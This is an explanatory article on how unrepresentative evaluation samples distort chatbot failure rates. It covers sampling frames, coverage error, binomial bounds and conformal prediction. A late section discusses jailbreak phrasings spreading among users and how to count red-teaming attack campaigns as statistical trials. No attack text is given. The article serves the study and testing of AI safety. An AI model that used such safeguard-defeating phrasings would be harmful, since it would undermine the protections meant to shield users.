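# When AI evaluation samples do not represent the people who use the system

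## Samples, user populations and failure rates

An AI evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI system a set of inputs and grades its responses. For a chatbot, the inputs are prompts (the messages users type) or whole conversations. The result is usually a failure rate, or risk, which is the share of responses that count as bad under a fixed grading rule, for instance because they insult someone or invent a source. The grader is often a language model with written instructions, because there can be hundreds of thousands of responses to grade. Developers publish failure rates in system cards, the safety testing documents released with new models.

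Users send a popular chatbot far more messages than any test contains, so evaluators have to use a sample to estimate how often the system fails across the whole population of messages. Pollsters make the same kind of inference when they question two thousand voters about an election. Since the 1930s, they have studied how these inferences go wrong, and much of the vocabulary for the problem comes from their work.

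### Target population, frame and sample

In section 3.3.1 ("Representation") of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, Matthew Salganik distinguishes the population a researcher wants to know about, the people on the researcher's list, the people picked from that list, and the people who answer. These distinctions apply to AI systems with little change. The *target population* is all the use that a claim about risk covers over a stated period, counted in users, conversations or turns (single messages or replies). The *sampling frame* is the list or log a tester can draw from. The *evaluation sample* is the prompts or conversations the tester runs the system on.

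An evaluation sample can differ from the user population even when the tester owns the product. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used OpenAI's logs of earlier conversations to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave after release. For their main experiments, they could use only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. They also left out Temporary Chats, employees, enterprise customers, software that calls the model directly, and any conversation with a file attached. Although about 1.3 million conversations remained, Williams and colleagues warn that their rates best represent this filtered traffic.

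*Coverage error* arises when part of the target population is not in the frame. The University of Michigan's glossary entry *Coverage error* uses the term more widely, for any failure of the frame and the population to match one to one, such as one person with two accounts or test traffic that belongs to no real user. *Nonresponse* occurs when units in the frame are missing from the sample because they refuse, opt out or do not answer. Which term applies depends on the frame. A user who switches off data sharing is a nonrespondent if the frame is a list of accounts, but falls under coverage error if the frame is a log of shared conversations.

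Salganik points out that leaving people off the list from which a sample is drawn biases an estimate only when they differ systematically from the people on it. For an AI system, the relevant difference is how often the system fails each group.

### Where test prompts come from

Most evaluation prompts are not randomly sampled from real use. According to Williams and colleagues, the industry usually combines synthetic prompts, prompts written by staff, and real prompts that staff pick because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a hybrid method in which policy experts specify an imaginary user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model writes that user's side of the conversation. Anthropic's single-message tests of harmful requests cover seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, and leave out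 speakers of all other languages.

Evaluation samples can also come from user complaints. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test of factual accuracy on conversations that users had flagged as containing errors. Other samples come from volunteers, such as the people who got free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and agreed in return to the release of their transcripts in the public dataset WildChat. Testers can also pay a panel of people to chat with the system.

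Hard prompts are useful because a test that produces no failures cannot show whether a new model improves on the last one, and because a rare but grave failure may never turn up in an ordinary sample. But the failure rate on hard prompts is not the rate in ordinary use, as developers acknowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says of its benchmark of difficult conversations: "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." The card adds a similar caution to its tests of how the model treats teenagers.

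### One model, two failure rates

Suppose that the use of a system divides into groups, and that the system has its own failure rate in each. The overall failure rate is then a weighted average:

R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₖrₖ

Here pᵢ is the share of use that falls in group i, and rᵢ is the failure rate within that group. The rates rᵢ depend on the model and on how people in the group use it, while the shares pᵢ depend only on who uses the model and for what. R therefore depends on both the model and the user mix, so "the model's failure rate" is incompletely specified without the shares pᵢ.

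In a hypothetical example, a developer tests a chatbot on 10,000 prompts from three groups: routine chats, chats in less-tested languages, and long emotional conversations. Routine chats make up 90 percent of the sample because they were easy to collect, but they make up only 60 percent of real use.

| Group | Share of sample | Share of real use | Failure rate in group | Expected failures per 10,000, sample mix | Expected failures per 10,000, real mix |
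|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine chats | 90% | 60% | 0.1% | 9 | 6 |
| Less-tested languages | 9% | 30% | 0.5% | 4.5 | 15 |
| Long emotional conversations | 1% | 10% | 2% | 2 | 20 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | 15.5 (0.155%) | 41 (0.41%) |

The developer can expect to report a failure rate of about 0.155 percent, but users of the same model experience a rate of 0.41 percent, more than two and a half times as high. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*, meaning that the mix of inputs changes while the failure rate for each kind of input stays the same.

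The skewed mix also misrepresents which conversations cause the most failures. Routine chats produce 58 percent of the expected failures in the sample, so a developer who reads the failing transcripts will probably work on those chats first. In actual use, routine chats produce 15 percent of expected failures and long emotional conversations produce almost half, although the test should turn up only two failures in long emotional conversations.

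The gap between the two averages is the sum of each group's change in share multiplied by its failure rate. The changes are −30 points at 0.1 percent, +21 points at 0.5 percent and +9 points at 2 percent, which gives a gap of 0.255 percentage points. If all three groups had the same failure rate, the terms would cancel and the wrong mix would not affect the average. The largest errors therefore come from groups that are scarce in the sample and have high failure rates. This combination is plausible, because people who seldom test a system on a group probably know little about how it fails for that group.

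The example makes the strong assumption that the emotional conversations in the sample resemble those in use. Each group contains a mix of conversations, and if the hundred test conversations come from staff imagining distress while the real ones come from people in distress, the 2 percent figure may not apply to real use. Narrower groups reduce this problem but leave fewer test cases in each.

The choice of prompts can greatly affect a model's measured failure rate. Williams and colleagues compare GPT-5.4's failure rates on OpenAI's benchmark of challenging prompts with those in actual ChatGPT traffic. The model produced disallowed harassment 21 percent of the time on the challenging prompts, but in only 63.4 of every 100,000 turns in traffic (about 0.06 percent), a rate roughly 330 times lower. OpenAI reports a similar gap for the model's successor, GPT-5.5, with 17.8 percent on challenging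 prompts and an estimated 0.056 percent of turns on representative ones. The estimate comes from *deployment simulation*, in which testers cut off a logged conversation after a user message and have the new model write the next reply. The part of the conversation they keep is called a *conversation prefix*.

A sample of hard prompts may still miss failures that occur in real use. In the same table from Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the challenging prompts for extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, yet graders found 4.6 and 11.4 cases per 100,000 turns in traffic. The sample can also misrepresent which failures are more common. On the challenging prompts, harassment was about three times as common as disallowed sexual content (21 against 6.7 percent), but in traffic sexual content was the more common of the two, at 110.2 cases per 100,000 turns. A developer who used the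 benchmark to rank these two categories by frequency would put them in the wrong order.

Anthropic's results on suicide and self-harm suggest that the type of conversation matters as well as the topic. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation), Claude Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.3 percent of single risky messages, but behaved appropriately throughout only 60 percent of longer simulated conversations, give or take 14 points. These numbers do not isolate the effect of length, because a single lapse fails a long conversation. Still, any average over both kinds of conversation will depend heavily on how many of each the tester includes. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer app, the figures rose to 100 percent for single messages and 94 percent for longer conversations, so "the model" in the formula has to mean the model with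 whatever instructions it has when people use it.

Users' reactions to a model can also differ between samples. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how much a refusal lowers the chance that a user sends another message. For the same version of GPT-4o on the same platform, the estimated drop was 7.6 percentage points in general traffic and 2.9 points in a pool chosen to contain more risky prompts. Kireyev concludes that the effect of a refusal depends partly on the user population, and warns against applying these estimates to consumer products because the people in WildChat and similar datasets tend to be enthusiasts and testers.

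### Bias, variance and the size of the sample

Whether collecting more data improves a doubtful estimate depends on the kind of error. Bit by Bit's *3.3 The total survey error framework* distinguishes two kinds by imagining the same survey run 1,000 times. The spread of the results is the *variance*, and the distance between their average and the true value is the *bias*.

In the running example the variance is modest. With 10,000 prompts, about 95 percent of repeated tests would give a rate within 0.08 percentage points of 0.155 percent. The bias is −0.255 points, because the tests scatter around 0.155 when the truth is 0.41. Collecting more prompts in the same proportions changes only the scatter:

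| Prompts in the test | Range of about 95% of results | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.08% to 0.23% | 0.41% |
| 100,000 | 0.13% to 0.18% | 0.41% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.147% to 0.163% | 0.41% |

With more prompts, the interval narrows around the wrong failure rate. A million prompts would leave the developer much more confident but no closer to the rate that users experience. By the usual measure of total error (the square of the bias plus the variance), a simple random sample of about 630 real conversations would do as well as an unlimited supply of prompts in the skewed mix. The bias is large enough to make the two equal even though the estimate from 630 conversations, with only two or three expected failures, is very rough.

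The standard historical case is the 1936 poll by the American magazine *Literary Digest*, which mailed ballots to 10 million people to predict the presidential election. According to *Bit by Bit*, 2.4 million came back and pointed to a clear win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide. A random sample of that size would have had a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point. *Bit by Bit* attributes the failure both to the mailing list, which came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations and so favoured the wealthy, and to nonresponse, because Landon's supporters were more likely to reply. But *Sample representation in the social sciences* cites a 1976 article by Bryson that rejects the popular explanation about the lists and attributes the failure to nonresponse. The distinction matters in practice because a better mailing list does not correct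 for nonresponse.

Correcting for a skewed sample usually reduces bias but makes the estimates vary more. This is not always worthwhile, because a method with a small bias and little variation can come closer to the truth than an unbiased method whose results vary widely.

All of this concerns *representation*, or whose conversations are in the test. Survey researchers treat *measurement* as a separate source of error, and in AI evaluation much of it comes from the grader. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) argues that evaluations with a language model as judge report too little variance, if any. The ranges in the table above assume a perfect grader, so they are a best case. The paper offers a way to estimate the missing variance from a small pilot study, but acknowledges that its method cannot show whether the prompts cover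 what they should, and better grading does not reduce that coverage error.

### Terms for correcting a skewed sample

Statisticians have tools for working with samples like the developer's, and the tools come with some vocabulary of their own.

| Term | Meaning | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk guarantee | A statement that the failure rate is below a stated level, with a stated confidence | "Below 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence": reasonable for the sample's mix, false for real use |
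| Response propensity | The probability that a given unit, if selected, ends up in the data | 0.5 for emotional conversations, if half the people who hold them opt out of logging |
| Importance weight | How much more common a kind of input is in the target population than in the evaluation sample | 10 for emotional conversations (10 percent of use, 1 percent of the sample); about 0.67 for routine chats |
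| Overlap | The condition that every kind of input found in the target population can also occur in the evaluation sample | Holds for the three groups; would fail if the developer could collect no emotional conversations |
| Effective sample size | The size of the simple random sample that would give the same precision as the weighted or self-selected one | Fewer than 10,000 once the hundred emotional conversations have to stand for a tenth of all use |
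| Exchangeability | The condition that test cases and future cases could trade places in a shuffle without changing their joint distribution | Fails, because emotional conversations are ten times as common among the future cases |

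## What a risk guarantee promises and how a changed user mix breaks it

Developers often want to turn a measured failure rate into a risk guarantee. The statistical methods for doing this differ in what they guarantee, but all require the test cases to resemble future ones in a precise sense, and the developer in the running example breaks that condition.

### The exact binomial bound

Suppose that a system fails with the same probability p on every test case, and that the results are independent. The number of failures in n cases then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. If a tester sees k failures, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would occur 5 percent of the time. This bound will be at or above the true failure rate in at least 95 percent of tests.

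With no failures, the calculation is short. All n cases pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the bound solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who read of a zero complication rate or have not yet had a disaster themselves.

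Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AI systems. If a model gives no harmful response to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57 percent, or one in 174. This result is informative, but it is weak evidence about rare harms. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass all 520 about 59 percent of the time, and bringing that chance below 5 percent would take roughly 3,000 prompts.

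A guarantee of this kind contains two numbers that are easy to confuse, the confidence level and the reliability threshold. The confidence level (95 percent, say) concerns the uncertainty from running a limited number of tests. The threshold is the highest failure rate the developer will accept, which data cannot determine. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the exact bound to programs that learn to act by trial and error, makes this distinction. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses the same bound to limit the error rate of a language model that grades other models' answers.

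Test prompts are often not independent, because developers may write many of them from one template, and a model that fails on one will probably fail on others. Kaur calculates that with ten prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 between their results, the variance of the estimated failure rate nearly doubles. Testers also have to count failures and cases in the same unit. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported four flagged prompts out of 328, which gives a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. Users receive individual responses, and Kaur points out that the published figures are not enough to calculate the failure rate per response.

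Even when the cases are independent and the unit is clear, p describes only the population the cases came from. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark from its accuracy more generally, and notes that evaluators may not make clear which they are estimating.

### A correct calculation and a false claim

In the running example, the developer expects 15.5 failures in 10,000 prompts. Suppose the test produces 16. The exact bound is then about 0.24 percent, and the developer announces with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below that level. The calculation is correct, and the claim is true for a population in which routine chats make up 90 percent of use, but it is false for the actual users, whose failure rate is 0.41 percent.

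Bad luck does not explain the developer's wrong bound. The test would need at least 31 failures, twice the expected number, to give a bound above 0.41 percent, and that would happen in about one test in 3,000. The method is therefore wrong almost every time, although it should be wrong at most one time in 20.

Testing more prompts in the same proportions narrows the range around the wrong rate, which moves the upper bound further from the true rate. With 155 failures in 100,000 prompts, the upper bound falls to 0.18 percent. The developer could instead keep the limit at 0.25 percent and claim more confidence. If the true rate were 0.25 percent, a test of 10,000 prompts would produce 16 or fewer failures about 4 percent of the time, but a test of 100,000 would produce 155 or fewer less than once in a billion. Ten times the data therefore raises the developer's confidence in the false claim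 "below 0.25 percent" from 96 percent to near certainty.

Kaur makes the general point that a clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no limit on the failure rate under another, unless some further assumption connects the two. All the failures could occur on prompts that the test almost never includes but users send constantly.

One possible connection is a limit on how far apart the two distributions are. According to *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026), a tester who uses a stand-in for the real distribution of use will misestimate the risk by at most the *total variation distance* between the two, multiplied by the largest possible loss. In the running example, this distance is the share of conversations that would have to change group to turn one mix into the other, as long as each group's conversations are alike in both mixes. It is 30 percent because routine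 chats fall from 90 to 60 percent of the total. If a failure counts as a loss of 1, the estimate can be off by up to 30 percentage points, and the developer can claim only that the failure rate is below about 30.24 percent.

That claim is true but useless. If the developer knew that no group had a failure rate above 2 percent, the allowance would shrink to 0.6 points, and the developer could make the more informative claim that the failure rate is below 0.84 percent. But the developer would need to know that the 2 percent limit holds even for the groups with the fewest test cases.

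More sophisticated bounds also depend on the test sample representing the target population. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the probability that the next case will reveal a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen, and the bound remains valid whenever they decide to stop testing. The paper checks this by treating 4,961 sessions from a dataset called SWE-Chat as the entire population and drawing 3,000 of them at random, with replacement, in each of 1,000 trials. This is a sensible check of the mathematics, but it cannot show how the bound behaves on a skewed sample, because the test cases are drawn at random from the target population.

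### Conformal prediction and the rank argument

The binomial bound describes a system as it is. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, adjusts a system's output so that the error rate stays below a chosen level α. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the common "split" version, which sets aside some data with known answers as a *calibration set*:

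1. Without using the calibration set, choose a score that measures how badly an answer fits an input. For a model that predicts a number, this could be the distance between the prediction and the answer.
2. Compute the score of the correct answer for each of the n calibration cases.
3. Sort the scores and take the kth smallest as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new input, return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

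The returned set contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α. This holds even if the underlying model is very poor, although a poor model will produce large sets.

The proof depends only on the ranks of the scores. If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. Its chance of being among the k smallest is therefore k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α by the tester's choice of k. Ties can only increase this chance. The new score is among the k smallest of all n + 1 exactly when it does not exceed the kth smallest calibration score, so the tester can set the threshold before seeing the new case.

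Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Names drawn from a hat without replacement are exchangeable, although each draw affects the next. The method needs at least 19 calibration cases to limit errors to 5 percent, and at least 999 to limit them to 0.1 percent. With fewer cases, the threshold is infinite and the method returns every possible answer.

The same argument can set the threshold for a safety filter. Suppose the developer has collected 999 bad responses, and a classifier scores each one for how harmless it looks. The developer sorts them from lowest score to highest and sets the filter to block any response that scores no higher than the 950th. The filter will then catch the next bad response with probability 95 percent, provided that this response is exchangeable with the other 999.

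In the running example, long emotional conversations produce 13 percent of the failures in the sample but 49 percent of the failures in use. The filter might miss 1 percent of bad responses in routine chats, 5 percent in less-tested languages, and 23 percent in emotional conversations, where harm is harder to spot. It would then miss 5 percent of all failures in the sample, as the developer intended, but 13 percent of the failures that users meet.

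The conformal guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer could have drawn. The error rate for the one actually drawn may be higher or lower. When cases are independent and scores have no ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the coverage (the chance that the set contains the right answer) follows a beta distribution with variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2). With 999 cases and a target of 95 percent, the standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points. A developer who wants high confidence about a particular calibration set can aim for slightly more than 95 percent.

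### From coverage to average loss

An answer set either contains the truth or misses it, but many errors come in degrees. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any bounded loss that does not increase as the system becomes more cautious. The developer has a setting λ, such as the strictness of a filter, and picks the least cautious value for which

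(L₁(λ) + L₂(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration case i, and B is the largest possible loss. Adding B amounts to treating the next case as if it will have that loss.

To see why this works, suppose the developer could also observe the loss on the new case and chose the least cautious setting at which all n + 1 losses average at most α. That choice does not depend on the order of the cases, so under exchangeability the new case is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 losses, and its expected loss is at most α. The real rule uses B in place of the new case's loss, so it never picks a less cautious setting than this one. Since more caution cannot increase the loss, the expected loss is still at most α. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule reduces to split conformal prediction.

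Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tried the method on a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut, aiming to miss at most 10 percent of each polyp's pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits, each with 1,000 calibration images, the missed share averaged 9.87 percent. Because they split the images at random, the calibration and test images were exchangeable.

The developer in the running example has no such assurance. With a target of 0.2 percent, 10,000 prompts and a loss of 1 for each bad response, the rule accepts any setting that produces 19 or fewer bad responses. The developer's system produces 16 and passes, but in use it fails at twice the permitted rate.

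The condition on the loss can fail in practice, because a developer might want to count needless refusals as well as harmful answers, and a stricter filter can then increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct cases in which, without this condition, the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows that when the developer chooses among m settings using n independent cases, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most an amount of order √(log m / n). For 100 settings and 10,000 cases, the paper's bound on the excess is 1.8 percentage points. This is tolerable if the target is 20 percent, but it is more than four times the failure rate in the running example.

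*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve any valid rule of this type, again for exchangeable data.

### What weights can and cannot repair

Use can differ from the test in other ways besides a changed mix of inputs. The failure rate within a group can change, and so can the system itself, if the product does not match the set-up that testers used. The table adds each of these changes to the changed mix in the running example. The last column shows what the developer would estimate after weighting the three groups by their true shares of use.

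| Difference between test and use | Failure rate in use | Unweighted estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mix has changed | 0.41% | 0.155% | 0.41% |
| The mix has changed, and emotional conversations fail 4% of the time instead of 2% | 0.61% | 0.155% | 0.41% |
| The mix has changed, and the product lacks safety instructions that the test included, which doubles every group's failure rate | 0.82% | 0.155% | 0.41% |

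Weights correct the first case completely, because the rates rᵢ were already correct and the weights replace the wrong shares pᵢ with the right ones. This case is called covariate shift, and *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends conformal prediction to it by weighting the scores. The correction requires overlap, meaning that every group of users has test cases, and the developer must know or estimate the true shares.

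In the other two cases, the failure rates themselves are wrong, and weighting can't correct them because it changes only how much each test result counts. The problem is also harder to notice. A developer can detect a changed mix by comparing test prompts with logged messages, before anyone grades a response, but can detect a changed failure rate only by having responses from actual use graded.

When a group's failure rate differs between the test and real use, dividing the group further sometimes shows that the difference comes from a changed mix of smaller groups. Suppose the model fails in 1 percent of emotional conversations with fewer than fifty messages and in 3 percent of longer ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a rate of 2 percent, but if nine in ten real emotional conversations are long, the rate in use is 2.8 percent. The developer can correct this error by weighting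 the results by length as well as topic. But if real distress differs from staff members' imitations of it in an unrecorded way that affects the failure rate, the weighted estimate will still be wrong.

When a test doesn't match the product, testers need a different test. Reweighting the results Claude Fable 5.1 got without a system prompt could not have predicted how much better it did with the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app. Tools make the product harder to match. Williams and colleagues call tool use the hardest setting for deployment simulation, because a faithful replay can require testers to reconstruct things outside the conversation that change over time. For example, an assistant that searched a company's files in March may find different files when testers replay the search in June.

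### Averages and groups

Suppose the developer solves all these problems and tests the real product on 10,000 conversations drawn at random from actual use. The developer would expect 41 failures and could then say with 95 percent confidence that the overall failure rate is below about 0.53 percent. That would be correct, but the model still fails 2 percent of the time in long emotional conversations, nearly four times that limit. The overall rate is low because the model rarely fails in the many routine chats.

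The developer can instead compute a separate bound for each group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups of patients by age or gender. Conformal prediction can similarly use a separate threshold for each group, calculated only from that group's calibration cases. The textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates proves that this gives the intended coverage within every group.

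Bounding the failure rate for each group requires a separate sample from each group. The developer's original test had two failures in 100 emotional conversations, which gives an upper bound of 6.2 percent for that group. Even with no failures, the bound would have been 3 percent. To bound the failure rate below 0.1 percent in each of fifty languages, a tester would need about 3,000 failure-free conversations in each language, or 150,000 in total.

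The groups also cannot shrink to a single input each. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if inputs vary so finely that each exact input has zero probability of recurring, any method that guarantees coverage for every input under every possible distribution is uninformative. When the answers are numbers, its prediction intervals have infinite expected length.

The reason is that a finite sample cannot rule out rare exceptions. Imagine that one particular message makes up a millionth of all use and has a very strange correct answer. A calibration set of 1,000 cases will almost certainly not include it, so the method will behave as if the message did not exist. The guarantee must still cover this message, so the returned set must already include the strange answer with probability at least 1 − α. The same reasoning applies to every message and every answer. Similarly, a tester who has never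 tried a message can bound the failure rate on it only by assuming that it resembles messages already tested.

### People who search for failures

All of these guarantees assume that future inputs are drawn from a distribution that does not react to the system. That assumption is reasonably accurate for most people who use a chatbot to plan meals or fix code, but not for people who are trying to make the system fail, because they choose each message based on its last response and share what works.

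In the formula for the overall failure rate, this means the share pᵢ can depend on the rate rᵢ. Suppose an odd phrasing always defeats the model's safeguards, and one message in a million happens to use it. It adds 0.0001 percentage points to the failure rate, and a test of 10,000 random messages has a 99 percent chance of missing it. If someone posts the phrasing online and its share grows to one message in 1,000, it adds 0.1 points, raising the rate in the running example from 0.41 to 0.51 percent. The rate rises even though the model has not changed and the original sample was representative when the developer drew it.

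Hiring people to attack the model (*red-teaming*) tests for this more directly, but applying the binomial bound to the results is not straightforward. In Kaur's view, an expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial, because the messages are neither independent nor drawn from the same distribution. A second trial would require starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Kaur thinks that evaluators who misuse the statistics in their own favour are most likely to do so by counting each message as a trial.

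A single campaign can still be strong evidence if it separates unsafe models from acceptable ones. In Kaur's illustrative calculation, one attack procedure succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it fails against a model, that is as strong evidence that the model is acceptable as about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure, when the benchmark has to distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. A second procedure succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of acceptable ones, and five failed attacks with it provide less evidence than one with the first. To know the 90 percent figure, testers have to try the procedure on a model they already know is unsafe. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their attacks succeed against them.

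## Defining the user population and listing who is missing

A failure rate describes only the population that the test cases came from, so an evaluator should choose that population before choosing any prompts. The evaluator first states the population and the period, then chooses what to count, describes the log or list that supplies the sample, lists what that source leaves out, and works out how much the omissions could change the result.

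### The population and the period

In the running example, "all use of the chatbot" is too vague to define the target population. It doesn't specify whether to count the developer's own staff, business customers, programs that call the model, or people who chat without logging in. A better definition is "every message that people send to the consumer app in the three months after release", because anyone can use it to decide whether a given message counts.

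The statement also determines which absences are errors. Business customers are outside this population, so leaving them out of the log is not an error, although the developer can then claim nothing about them. People who have switched off data sharing are in the population, so their absence is an error even if their conversations are hard to obtain. If the developer defined the population as whatever the log contains, the coverage error would be zero by definition, but most readers would still take the published rate to describe all the app's users.

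A claim about a new model covers future use, which may differ from the past use recorded in a log. Williams and colleagues list several reasons for this, including new applications, new third-party tools, world events and seasonal patterns. For example, if many users are students, a log from August will contain little homework. Changes in privacy rules can also alter which conversations a developer may use. The developer should therefore state which dates the log and the claim each cover.

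### Users, conversations or turns

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users. Fifty are heavy users who know how to get good answers, and the rest send two messages each.

| Group | Users | Turns per user | Total turns | Failure rate per turn | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.1% | 5 |
| Light users | 950 | 2 | 1,900 | 1% | 19 |
| All | 1,000 | | 6,900 | | 24 |

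Heavy users are 5 percent of users but produce 72 percent of turns. Their failure rate is 0.1 percent, and the rate for light users is 1 percent. The average failure rate is 0.35 percent over turns (24/6,900) and 0.96 percent over users (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 1). Both figures are correct, and the second is almost three times the first because light users count for much more in the average over users.

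A developer could also report the share of users who see at least one failure. If failures are independent, that share is 9.5 percent for heavy users, 2 percent for light users and 2.4 percent overall. Heavy users have a lower failure rate per turn, but they are almost five times as likely to see a failure because they send so many messages.

Averaging over turns is better for forecasting how many bad responses the system will produce in total, while averaging over users better describes the service a typical person gets. When a single bad response can do serious harm, as with advice about suicide, the share of people who ever receive one may matter most.

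The way evaluators draw a sample determines how much weight each conversation gets, and they often don't state this choice. Williams and colleagues draw user turns uniformly, so a conversation with fifty turns has fifty times the weight of a conversation with one. In OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) drew conversations at random and then picked a message from each, whereas the company's later statistics come from a uniform draw of messages. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, this change alone causes some differences in the reported shares.

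The effect on a failure rate can be large. In the running example, suppose the shares of real use are measured in turns, and emotional conversations have five times as many turns as the others. Emotional conversations would then make up 10 percent of turns but only about 2 percent of conversations. Testing one random turn from each conversation would give a failure rate of 0.27 percent instead of 0.41 percent, with the same model and users.

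Counting turns also gives more weight to experienced users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people send 50 percent more messages a day than they did at first, and have tried twice as many kinds of task. Newcomers who misunderstand what the system can do therefore count for less in an average over turns than in an average over users.

### How a missing group biases the result

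Let m be the share of the target population that is missing from the frame, Rc the failure rate among the covered part, and Rm the failure rate among the missing part. The true rate is

R = (1 − m)Rc + mRm

An evaluator who tests only the covered part will estimate Rc. Subtracting R from Rc gives the coverage bias:

Rc − R = m(Rc − Rm)

The bias is the missing share multiplied by the difference between the two failure rates. It is zero if nobody is missing, or if the system fails as often for the missing users as for the covered ones. As with a skewed mix, more testing within the same frame cannot reduce the bias.

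So far, the running example has treated 0.41 percent as the failure rate for all use. Suppose instead that the developer got this figure from logs that contain only 80 percent of turns, and that the model fails in 1 percent of the missing turns. The bias is 0.2 × (0.41 − 1), or about −0.12 percentage points, and the true rate is 0.53 percent. Importance weights cannot correct this bias if the missing turns are of a kind that never appears in the logs, because there are no logged turns of that kind to weight more heavily.

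The missing share has to be measured in the same unit as the failure rate. If half of the fifty heavy users in the earlier example opted out of logging, the logs would be missing only 2.5 percent of users but 36 percent of turns. A developer who reported the 2.5 percent next to a failure rate per turn would greatly understate the gap.

### Bounds on an unseen failure rate

Usually the evaluator does not know Rm. Without further information, it could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, which gives

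(1 − m)Rc ≤ R ≤ (1 − m)Rc + m

With 20 percent of turns missing and a covered rate of 0.41 percent, the true rate lies between 0.33 and 20.33 percent. The interval is always as wide as the missing share. An interval 20 points wide might still be informative for a common failure, but for a rare one the upper limit is too high to be useful. To show without any assumptions that the overall rate is below 1 percent, the developer could miss no more than about 0.6 percent of turns.

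Few people would believe that a chatbot fails on every message that nobody has tested. If the evaluator is willing to assume that the missing part fails at most k times as often as the covered part, the upper limit becomes

R ≤ Rc × (1 + m(k − 1))

The table shows how much this multiplies the covered rate.

| Missing share | Missing part fails at most 2 times as often | At most 5 times | At most 10 times |
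|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.45 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 | 5.5 |

With 20 percent missing and a factor of five, the developer can bound the overall rate at 1.8 times the covered rate, or 0.74 percent. This bound is much more useful than "below 20.33 percent", but the improvement comes entirely from the assumption about people whose conversations are not in the data. The developer should publish the factor next to the result so that readers can substitute their own.

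Working backwards from the claim can be easier. For the developer's claim that the overall failure rate is below 0.5 percent to be true, the rate for the missing turns must be below (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.41)/0.2, or 0.86 percent, which is slightly more than twice the rate for the logged turns. A reader who knows something about the missing users can judge whether their failure rate is likely to be that high.

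These calculations treat the covered rate as known. If it comes from a test, the developer can use its upper confidence bound instead. For 10,000 randomly drawn turns, that bound was 0.53 percent, and multiplying by 1.8 gives 0.95 percent. The 95 percent confidence level accounts for random sampling error but not for uncertainty about the factor of five.

Groups are missing for different reasons, so a single factor for everyone is crude. The developer can instead list each missing group with its size and a limit on its failure rate. The figures below are hypothetical.

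| Missing group | Share of all turns | Assumed limit, relative to logged turns | Addition to the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who opt out of data sharing | 12% | 2 times | 0.05 points |
| Conversations with attached files | 5% | 3 times | 0.04 points |
| Temporary chats | 3% | 10 times | 0.11 points |
| All missing turns | 20% | | 0.20 points |

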